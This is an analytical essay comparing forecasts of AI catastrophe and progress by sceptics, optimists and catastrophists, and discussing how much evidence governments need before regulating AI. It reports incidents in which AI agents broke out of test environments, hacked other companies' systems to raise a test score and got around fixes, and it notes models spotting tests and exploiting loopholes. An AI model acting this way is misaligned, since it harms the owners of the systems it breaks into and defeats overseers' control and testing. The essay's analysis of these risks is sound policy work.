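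These results concern what AI can do. Whether it will improve people's lives as forecast is still unsettled, and a proof about prime numbers is weak evidence that it will. A new drug needs human trials, which take years however quickly someone came up with it. Amodei allowed for such delays in his 2024 essay and still expected progress to be about ten times faster than normal. Researchers could check that forecast by tracking whether the number of new treatments that pass large trials each year rises.

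Both men also give warnings. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports Amodei's fear that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, and Altman's support for slowing down. Their hopes and fears are compatible, since both rest on the premise that extremely capable AI is coming soon. Ball similarly doubts that "boosters" and "doomers" are as different as they appear, since both proclaim the technology's power. Evidence of rapid progress therefore supports the premise of both forecasts but does little to show which is right.

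### Zero per cent by 2030

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) notes that a few weeks earlier Huang had advised AI laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two remarks are compatible, since a laboratory can lose control of a system without ending the world.

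Huang named an event and a date, which is more than many forecasters do, but his prediction will be almost useless for judging him. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% over the decade to 2036 also gives humanity at least a 90% chance of surviving through 2030. Humanity's survival to January 2031 is therefore at most about 1.1 times as likely on Huang's view as on that person's.

A probability of literally zero also could not change with new evidence, because in probability theory evidence multiplies the odds a person started with, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Huang probably meant "negligible", but that could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion.

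Nvidia's Jensen Huang called predictions of extinction irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings* (2026). A few days later, Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions*, Huang demanded an end to doom predictions, which he called hurtful. If forecasters have neither comparable past cases nor a tested theory, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, they can't derive a figure of 0% any more than one of 10%.

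He had made a claim in January that is easier to check. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* quotes him as saying that "90% of the messaging" about AI concerned the end of the world and pessimism, and that this was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer. In the 27-country news study by Allaham and colleagues, existential risk appeared in just under 3% of articles about AI, and reported harms of any kind appeared in 38%. The study ends in October 2024 and leaves out social media, but news coverage would have had to change enormously in 15 months for his figure to be right about news. The claim about investment needs different evidence, such as spending on safety research before and after widely publicised warnings.

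Huang has also said that AI leaders who warn of doom "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (reported by Hong, 2026). Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that many of them gave the same warnings before they had companies. Huang has an interest too, because his company sells AI chips and a slowdown would reduce its sales.

### "Doomer" as a political label

Huang objected to the "doomer narrative" partly because of regulation. In *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*, Landymore quotes him as saying that doomer messages lead to policy, which "may affect the industry in some way". Huang granted in the same interview that doomers say many sensible things.

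Parts of the industry also pay for political campaigns. Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). In November 2025 the group announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, a New York legislator and congressional candidate who had sponsored a bill that would require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

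A person can support a bill like that without expecting anyone to go extinct. In arguments over such bills, "doomer" can refer to people who predict extinction or mass unemployment, and also to people who want companies to publish their safety plans. An opponent who has made extinction sound absurd can then use the word to dismiss a reporting requirement whose justification never depended on extinction.

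Some attacks go further. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, lists an essay by the writer Robert Wright that accuses the pro-AI lobby of smearing Senator Bernie Sanders, Max Tegmark and others as China's stooges. Shapira and Wright both take AI risk seriously, so neither is neutral. Shapira also lists a New York Times report that Brockman backed out of giving the super PAC a second $25 million, so industry support for it is not solid.

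### Why AI might spread slowly

The most developed sceptical forecast is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They divide technological change into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms adopt those products, and society slowly reorganises around them. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden improvement in AI models need not produce a sudden change in the economy.

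The need for safety slows the spread of AI wherever mistakes can do serious harm. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which helped it flag cases that a doctor had already spotted. Self-driving cars took more than two decades of road testing because companies couldn't let them learn by crashing millions of times. The program AlphaZero, by contrast, learned to play superhuman chess in hours by playing itself.

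Organisations are slow to make use of new technology even where safety hardly matters. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electricity had little measurable effect on productivity. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings, production lines and jobs. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

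Narayanan and Kapoor offer some predictions as tests of their view. They expect slow adoption to remain the norm in high-stakes tasks, and the automation of AI research to increase gradually. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both abilities by comparing AI with skilled humans. A clear success by AI would refute the predictions. They can't be confirmed by a failure in any one year, because they have no deadline.

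*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a point-by-point reply from the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that hospital prediction tools are a poor guide to chatbots. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it can install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask what is missing. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another survey found that use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

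These figures count people who use AI at all, so Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier objection about working hours applies to them. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a bad measure of importance, since an official could get the formula for a country's tariffs from a chatbot in one session. That is a fair point about influence, but a doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision, so the 76% doesn't show that AI has replaced much medical judgement.

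They also reject the lesson drawn from the long delay in self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns rather than a limit on how fast anything can learn. They too expect gradual change. They compare rapid self-improvement to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jump in height but is too steep to ski down.

Their main disagreement is about who has to adopt AI. In *AI 2027*, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. A company that builds AI can use it for research without permission from outside institutions such as hospitals, and if that research produces superintelligence, other barriers may fall quickly. The AI Futures Project expected this kind of self-improvement loop roughly between 2027 and 2035.

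Events in 2026 supported each side on a different point. The AI Futures Project was right that AI companies would adopt their own products fast, as Claude's growing share of the research at Anthropic shows. Adoption in the wider economy has been closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Thezvi reports that purchases through AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, but the base was so small that they had not yet affected the economy as a whole. A few more quarters of similar growth would change this conclusion about the wider economy.

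The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They wrote that AI's risks arise mainly from its deployment, so the speed of research matters less. But OpenAI had never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in July 2026, and the damage happened during a test. One incident doesn't refute a claim about where most risks arise, but this one shows that slow adoption by hospitals and factories doesn't protect against an accident at an AI company. Slow diffusion is much better evidence against sudden mass unemployment, which requires thousands of employers to change how they work, than against a loss of control, which may require only one careless laboratory.

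### What an absence can prove

Other sceptics argue from what has not happened. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compared the arguments of *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the evidence available by November 2025. He found no case of sustained self-improvement, of autonomous strategic awareness or of lethal misalignment that engineers could not correct. He concluded that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe.

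This kind of argument is legitimate, because if a theory predicts that something should already be visible, its absence counts against the theory. The strength of this evidence depends on how soon the theory predicts signs should appear. El Louadi stresses that 60 years had passed since I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, but nobody expected the computers of 1975 to redesign themselves. *AI 2027* placed the critical events in 2027. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an explosion will ever happen and that, if it will, there was a 5% chance of clear signs by November 2025. Seeing none should lower their estimate only from 50% to about 49%.

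Two of El Louadi's graphs are also weaker than they look. One shows AI's error rate in predicting text, known as its loss, falling smoothly for years with no sudden acceleration. El Louadi calculated this line from growth in computing power and a known scaling law instead of plotting measured losses, so it can't show whether actual losses departed from that law. The other shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, shrinking from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose sharply. Scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach full marks, whether or not research is becoming less productive.

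In November 2026 OpenAI published actual measurements of how well its base models predict text, a release that thezvi covers in *AI #197*. METR calculated from them, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Some other items on El Louadi's list also look different a year later, though not all of them:

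| Absent in November 2025, according to El Louadi | A year later |
|---|---|
| Sustained self-improvement without people | AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but people still supervise it |
| Any acceleration in the fall of loss | OpenAI's measurements show one |
| AI acting strategically on its own | About 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack that they had noted was outside their task |
| Lethal misalignment | Still absent |

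The first and third rows need qualifying. Research that humans supervise is not the closed loop that Good imagined, and OpenAI's agents were pursuing a test score, not power over people. El Louadi could reasonably say that his strict definitions remain unmet. But he argued that the absence of these things should make people more sceptical, so by the same reasoning, the appearance of early forms should make people somewhat less sceptical.

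### Pinker and Alexander

The longest public argument between a sceptic and someone worried about extinction began on 20 September 2026, when Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a debate on X. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling formal debates a spectator sport that rewards quick put-downs. He preferred bets on verifiable predictions to audience votes. He also stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

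Pinker first argues that catastrophists wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, an intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He also argues that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate.

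IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染"AI 末日"无助于应对风险*, a Chinese news report on the letter, also records Pinker's admission that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release products so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He proposes careful safety engineering with independent oversight, legal liability and human control.

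Alexander replied that his case needs no elaborate theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will probably be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just below the human level. He borrowed a joke from a 2017 paper that "proves" machines can never be bigger than people because size could mean height, weight or volume, an ambiguity that doesn't stop a cruise ship from being bigger than a person. He also cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores, which suggests that many of their abilities rise together.

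Alexander then went through Pinker's record. In 2022 both had joined an argument over why language models failed at simple problems, such as counting the trophies on a table after a third was added to the first two. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could add up the trophies. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote that he doubted it would "improve exponentially". By METR's measure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete has since grown exponentially.

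Alexander clearly won this part of the argument, as Pinker admits. But translating, writing sonnets and proving theorems require few experiments, so success at them is little evidence against Pinker's point that knowledge of the world requires experiments. The common factor in test scores also does not show that a desire for power rises with ability.

Catastrophists usually reply to that last point that an AI needs no desire for power to seek it, because money, computers and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. The July break-in is a small example of this, since OpenAI's agents took control of other people's computers only to get a better score. It also shows the limits of the reply, because the agents gave no sign of wanting control for anything beyond the test.

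In November Pinker answered at much greater length. He opened with the passage of *AI 2027* in which AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and noted that Alexander, a co-author, has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. He then observed that 2027, the year the authors had considered most likely, was about six weeks away. That is a little unfair, because the year referred to the arrival of superhuman AI, and in the story people die in 2030. A 2027 without mass deaths would not refute the ending, although a 2027 without superhuman AI would make the timetable look worse.

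*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, lists other exchanges. Pinker calls estimates like Alexander's "moods with decimal points". He is also reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves. Observers could track that disagreement by recording which power stations, chip factories and data centres can run without human staff. Robbins also notes that the two agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it.

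Four days after his rejoinder, Pinker appeared on Shermer's podcast. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) sums up the sceptical case in three questions: whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the odds of extinction come from. None of these questions depends on AI being weak, so Pinker's failed forecasts don't undermine them.

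### What a failed forecast of AI's abilities shows

Marcus is another sceptic who, like Pinker, expected too little. In March 2026 he wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that projections of imminent human-level AI had been far from accurate. He also quoted the writer Casey Mock, who judged that doomers' predictions had been wrong "nearly without exception". *AI 2027* has a better record than that. It got China and public opinion wrong but, by its authors' own grading, predicted only somewhat faster progress than occurred.

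Such misses are good reason to discount sceptics who say that AI is about to stop improving. They also undermine any argument that AI is too stupid to be dangerous. But they don't show that capable AI would be misaligned, that engineers would fail to correct it, or that it could kill anyone.

Whether superhuman AI will arrive soon and whether it would cause extinction are separate questions. Suppose a sceptic gives a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2035 and a 1% chance that it would then cause extinction, for a total risk of 0.2%. After a year of rapid progress, the sceptic raises the first figure to 80%. The total rises to 0.8%, which is four times as high but still small. Someone whose second figure was 50% would go from 10% to 40%. Progress in mathematics or programming changes the first figure a great deal, but the second depends on evidence about AI's aims and people's ability to control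 it.

Some sceptics already hold this combination of views. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan has argued that human-level AI may already exist. Yet he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI is like an alien invasion, a danger people fear mainly because of films. Rapid progress in AI doesn't undermine his position, but his comparison is weak because investigators have documented AI agents breaking into computer networks, and there is no comparable evidence of a threat from aliens.

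Sceptical headlines can also claim more than the evidence supports. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) relies on Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because they all involve critical assumptions that nobody can test. Vermeer and his colleagues had examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or altering the climate. They found that anyone attempting it would face major obstacles, but that the threat "cannot be ruled out". The unqualified "won't" in the headline is the newspaper's own claim, as is the column's statement that the misbehaving agents remained under their handlers' control. That statement is hard to reconcile with the way OpenAI's agents got around the company's repairs.

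The philosopher Carissa Véliz is more careful, but two of her claims are hard to reconcile. In a passage quoted in The Irish Times, she writes that predictions about AI vary so much because "we are clueless", yet she also thinks that superforecasters' low estimates are probably closer to the truth. If we are clueless, we have no more reason to trust low estimates than high ones.

| | Catastrophists | Techno-optimists | Sceptics |
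|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Theory and analogy, trends in AI's abilities, laboratory tests, the incidents of 2026 | Trends in AI's abilities, past benefits of technology | The slow spread of earlier technologies, past false alarms, the absence of a catastrophe |
| Precision | Ranges from monthly scenarios to "everyone dies" with no date | Dates for what AI will do, vaguer ones for cures and wealth | Clear mechanisms, few deadlines |
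| Record on AI's abilities | Broadly right, often somewhat early | Broadly right, often somewhat early | Often too low |
| Record on consequences | No catastrophe so far, but several smaller incidents of the predicted kind | Little of the predicted abundance so far | Closer on the wider economy, less so on incidents inside AI companies |

The absence of a catastrophe so far does little to favour the sceptics, because almost nobody had predicted one by now. *AI 2027* places the killing in 2030, Jacob Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. Everyone still being alive in December 2026 is the expected outcome under all three forecasts, and Pinker and Huang expected it too.

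## How much evidence a government needs before it acts

A government has to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows which forecasts are right. It must judge both whether a warning is probably true and whether the evidence is good enough to act on, and the answers can differ. Police clear a railway station after a bomb threat even though most such threats are hoaxes, while a jury that thinks a defendant is probably guilty must still acquit if it has a reasonable doubt. Likewise, a minister can think an AI catastrophe unlikely and still want strict rules, or think it likely and oppose a ban that would not prevent it.

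### The cost of a wrong answer

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so someone has to decide how much is enough, and the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, a company needs very strong evidence that a toxic ingredient in a drug is below the lethal dose, but it can ship a batch of belt buckles after checking a small sample, because a faulty buckle wouldn't kill anyone.

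Richard Jeffrey objected three years later that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. But researchers have to make judgements before they have a probability to report. Heather Douglas, who revived the subject in 2000, described a study of rats exposed to the pollutant dioxin. Pathologists looked at the same slides of liver tissue and disagreed about which showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as tumours will miss fewer real dangers but raise more false alarms. People who test AI models face the same choice when they decide whether to score an odd chess move as cheating or a blunder.

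AI companies have already acted on this kind of reasoning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025. Tests had not shown that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, but the developers could not rule it out. They evidently thought it would be worse to wrongly call the models safe than to add unnecessary safeguards.

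The more harm would result from wrongly dismissing a warning, the less proof a government needs before it acts. Greater potential harm does not make the danger more likely, and acting on a false alarm is harmful too, as the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 were.

### Probability times harm

Economists make the same trade-off explicit with an expected-value rule. A government should adopt a policy if

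probability of the catastrophe × harm it would do × share of the risk the policy removes > cost of the policy.

Suppose that the harm is 1,000, the policy costs 1 and it removes a tenth of the risk. At a probability of 3%, the median among AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the expected benefit is 0.03 × 1,000 × 0.1, or 3, which is well above the cost. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is only 0.38, and the government should leave the policy alone. The break-even probability is 1%. These amounts are invented, and changing the others can matter as much as changing the probability:

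| Probability | Harm | Share of risk removed | Expected benefit | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,000 | 10% | 3 | Yes |
| 0.38% | 1,000 | 10% | 0.38 | No |
| 3% | 1,000 | 2% | 0.6 | No |
| 0.38% | 10,000 | 10% | 3.8 | Yes |

People argue mostly about how likely a catastrophe is, but nobody has measured that or how much of the risk a pause or a licensing scheme would remove. If a pause moved research to less careful companies, it would increase the risk and do harm whatever the probability of catastrophe.

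The rule also gives strange results when the harm is enormous. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. Someone who counts every person who might ever be born as a victim of extinction can justify almost any policy in the same way. Leaving out future people only partly solves the problem. If the harm in the example is a million instead of 1,000, the break-even probability falls to 0.001%, and no existing evidence can show whether the risk from AI is above or below that. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even a 1% risk to billions of people would seem to justify stopping AI development, and they think it would be very unwise to do so based on numbers with no method behind them.

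### Precaution, fear and public reasons

Some rules for deciding when to act don't require an estimate of how likely the harm is. The best known is the precautionary principle, which governments adopted for serious or irreversible environmental damage in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Their version doesn't allow a lack of full proof to justify delay, but it gives little help in choosing a measure. Stronger versions ban the use of a technology until its makers have shown that it is safe.

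The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. A pause in AI development might delay a medicine or give a careless developer the lead. Tighter restrictions made American models less useful for analysing the break-in at Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, so the company used a Chinese model that anyone can download. Precaution can therefore count against delay as well as haste, and a government still has to compare the dangers on each side. Defenders of the principle can reply that extinction, unlike a delay to a medicine, is permanent. That is a good reason to give extinction extra weight, though the deaths of people waiting for the medicine are permanent too.

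In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, people should give more weight to the worse one. He reasoned that people may gamble with their own property but not with humanity's existence, and that humanity can do without the greatest benefits but cannot survive the greatest disaster. The main objection is that anyone can win an argument under this rule by imagining a worse outcome, with no better evidence. Opposite policies can also both risk disaster. A worldwide ban on advanced AI, for example, might require so much surveillance that it led to lasting tyranny. Jonas could answer that extinction is worse, since tyrannies eventually fall, but a government would still want to estimate the probability that the ban would prevent extinction.

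Narayanan and Kapoor argue on grounds of political legitimacy that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would accept the figure without asking for their evidence. A government that stops companies from releasing downloadable models owes the same kind of explanation to everyone who would have used them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on people who want costly restrictions. They leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think only high estimates are used to justify restrictions.

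This is a strong argument against basing a law on somebody's p(doom), but it treats unregulated development as the neutral option. A company that trains a dangerous model puts people at risk without their consent, and reasonable people can also reject the company's belief that the model is safe. Besides probabilities, the public can examine evidence such as the investigators' account of what OpenAI's agents did in July.

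Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. One of their readers asked whether the policies should also help if the risk were high. Better security for hospitals and power grids, for example, would help in both cases, because it protects against ordinary criminals as well as escaped AI agents. A ban on training more capable models would not meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, since it would cost a great deal and prevent little if the risk were negligible.

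### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. A government may lock in rules that do not work if it acts too early, or leave people unprotected if it waits for conclusive evidence.

Deciding when to act is harder for some dangers than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harm from AI-generated media and for AI's use in finding security flaws. For dangers that depend on more capable systems, researchers have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. In February 2026, using research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control with no clear way to regain it. They make no policy recommendations.

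Waiting will not necessarily produce better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability. Other evidence might come only from getting closer to the danger. According to the Korea Times column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worried Americans. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks".

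*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of proof makes evidence harder to get. Companies control much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could help an opponent in court. If no law requires such records, the evidence a government is waiting for may never exist.

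They also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. To show the similarity, they print three quotations without names and invite readers to guess the subject. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill. The resemblance shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the members of Congress did so. The same demand can be sensible, as it would have been in 1968 in reply to Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine.

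Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a compulsory nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they credited the European Union with nine of these. They credited Britain and the United States with one each, for setting up a government AI institute.

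To see what such information is worth in the expected-value example, suppose a government thinks 3% and 0.38% are equally likely to be the right probability. If it adopts the policy now, it gains 2 if the right figure is 3% and loses 0.62 if it is 0.38%, for an average gain of 0.69. If it could first find out which figure was right, it would adopt the policy only at 3%, and its average gain would be 1. The information is therefore worth up to 0.31, almost a third of the policy's cost, as long as the catastrophe does not happen while the government waits.

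Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible. The downside of outside audits is less clearly negligible, because they take up staff time and can expose trade secrets. A process rule also doesn't stop a company from documenting a danger and then carrying on, so good records will not be enough if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first real failure will be final.

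Casper and colleagues argued partly against a 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, who wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Casper's group called the essay's proposals unworkably vague and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies. In *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and a slightly larger group, including Narayanan, argued that policy should help produce evidence faster as well as draw on it. They recommended testing before release, more openness from companies, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for independent researchers. Much of this overlaps with the list of 15. The two groups still disagree mainly about how much proof governments need before imposing a burdensome restriction.

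### Measures that wait for a trigger

A government can also decide in advance what evidence would make it act. In an "if-then" commitment, a company or government names a finding and the measure it will take in response. For example, if a model under test broke into a real company's systems, its developer would have to stop such tests until outside investigators had found the cause. A similar rule about escapes from a test environment might have kept OpenAI from resuming its hacking tests days before the July break-in.

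Such a rule is easier to agree on than a ban, because a sceptic who expects nothing to happen also expects the rule to impose little burden. In the earlier example, the policy was worthwhile above a probability of 1%. Someone who starts at 0.38% would reach that threshold after a finding about 2.6 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Someone who starts at 3% would fall below it after a finding slightly more than three times as likely if no catastrophe is coming, so neither person needs overwhelming evidence to change their position on the policy. The hard part is agreeing before the test how much each result should count, since the two camps usually disagree about that afterwards.

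AI companies have already made promises of this kind. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause scaling its models or delay releasing them if they outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta later made similar commitments. But each company set its own thresholds and judges whether it has reached them, and METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed one.

A trigger can also come too late. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, Britain's AI Security Institute warned in November that signs of recursive self-improvement might be available only after it had begun. A government that took this seriously would choose an earlier trigger, such as the share of a company's research that AI does without human supervision. But an earlier trigger would produce more false alarms, so choosing one is another decision about inductive risk.

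### A proposed ban in Congress

On 3 September 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

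Sanders had relied on testimony in an earlier bill to halt the building of data centres. The findings in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (March 2026) quote Elon Musk comparing AI to "summoning the demon" and Dario Amodei on the loss of entry-level office jobs. By September Sanders could cite events, and his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the break-in at Hugging Face, quotes the agents' messages to one another, and notes that Anthropic and Meta had also admitted that their AI had hacked other companies. It also lists the companies' promises to pause and accuses them of taking no meaningful steps to honour them.

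These incidents are much better evidence than the earlier quotations, since outside investigators had examined the largest of them. They directly support rules on isolating models during tests, reporting incidents and letting outsiders investigate. The case for a permanent ban needs more evidence, because it depends on what superintelligence would do. To support the ban, the announcement relies on how serious the harm would be. It also argues that because AI has helped create new viruses, AI could help develop weapons that kill tens of millions of people. The announcement does not identify the viruses or say how much harder a weapon would be to make.

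The ban may also cover AI that doesn't pose the danger used to justify it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". On a plain reading, that could include models already on sale. The alternative definition, AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is much closer to what catastrophists fear. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text of the bill had not yet come out.

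Chi Onwurah, the British politician who chairs the House of Commons science committee, used the same incident for a more modest purpose. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter dated 4 September, she asked the AI minister what reporting rules covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough. The break-in justifies asking both questions, whatever the chance of extinction.

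### Burnham's tipping point

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point where AI could improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the international agreement he wants to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its four principles are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public.

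Burnham relied on a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him the day before. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's main conclusion, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" about this. It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

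Measurements support the claim that AI is improving fast. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the length of some hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. The AI Security Institute has also published reassuring results. In the December report, the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

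The claim about control is different, because a lack of evidence that safety methods will work is not evidence that they will fail. The institute's warning matters mainly because a failure could be so serious, which is how Rudner reasoned about the drug. The institute said it was uncertain, which makes its warning more credible, and Burnham repeated that uncertainty to the committee.

As further evidence, Burnham said that AI tools had enabled a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and that the authorities had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* points out that he gave no breakdown of the reports and that investigators had not established who was responsible for the attack. The reports may also have risen partly because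 organisations were looking harder for signs of AI. If people were using AI to attack computers, that is misuse, which is weak evidence about whether AI will escape control. Such attacks do support Burnham's plans to strengthen government cyber defences and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

Most of what Burnham proposed was less burdensome than a ban, so it needs less proof. It would also produce evidence, but only if someone funds the work. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the annual budget of the American counterpart to Britain's institute at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British figure. A government with such a small testing body will more often have to rely on the companies' own claims.

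### Beijing and Washington

Three days before Burnham spoke, the website of Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. The essay names no model, incident or study to support this, although its passage on inequality cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and receive 91% of the industry's venture capital. The warning about survival therefore rests on the gravity of the harm and gives no evidence of how likely extinction is, though it is good evidence of what the Party is willing to publish.

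The essay could have cited a Chinese example. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

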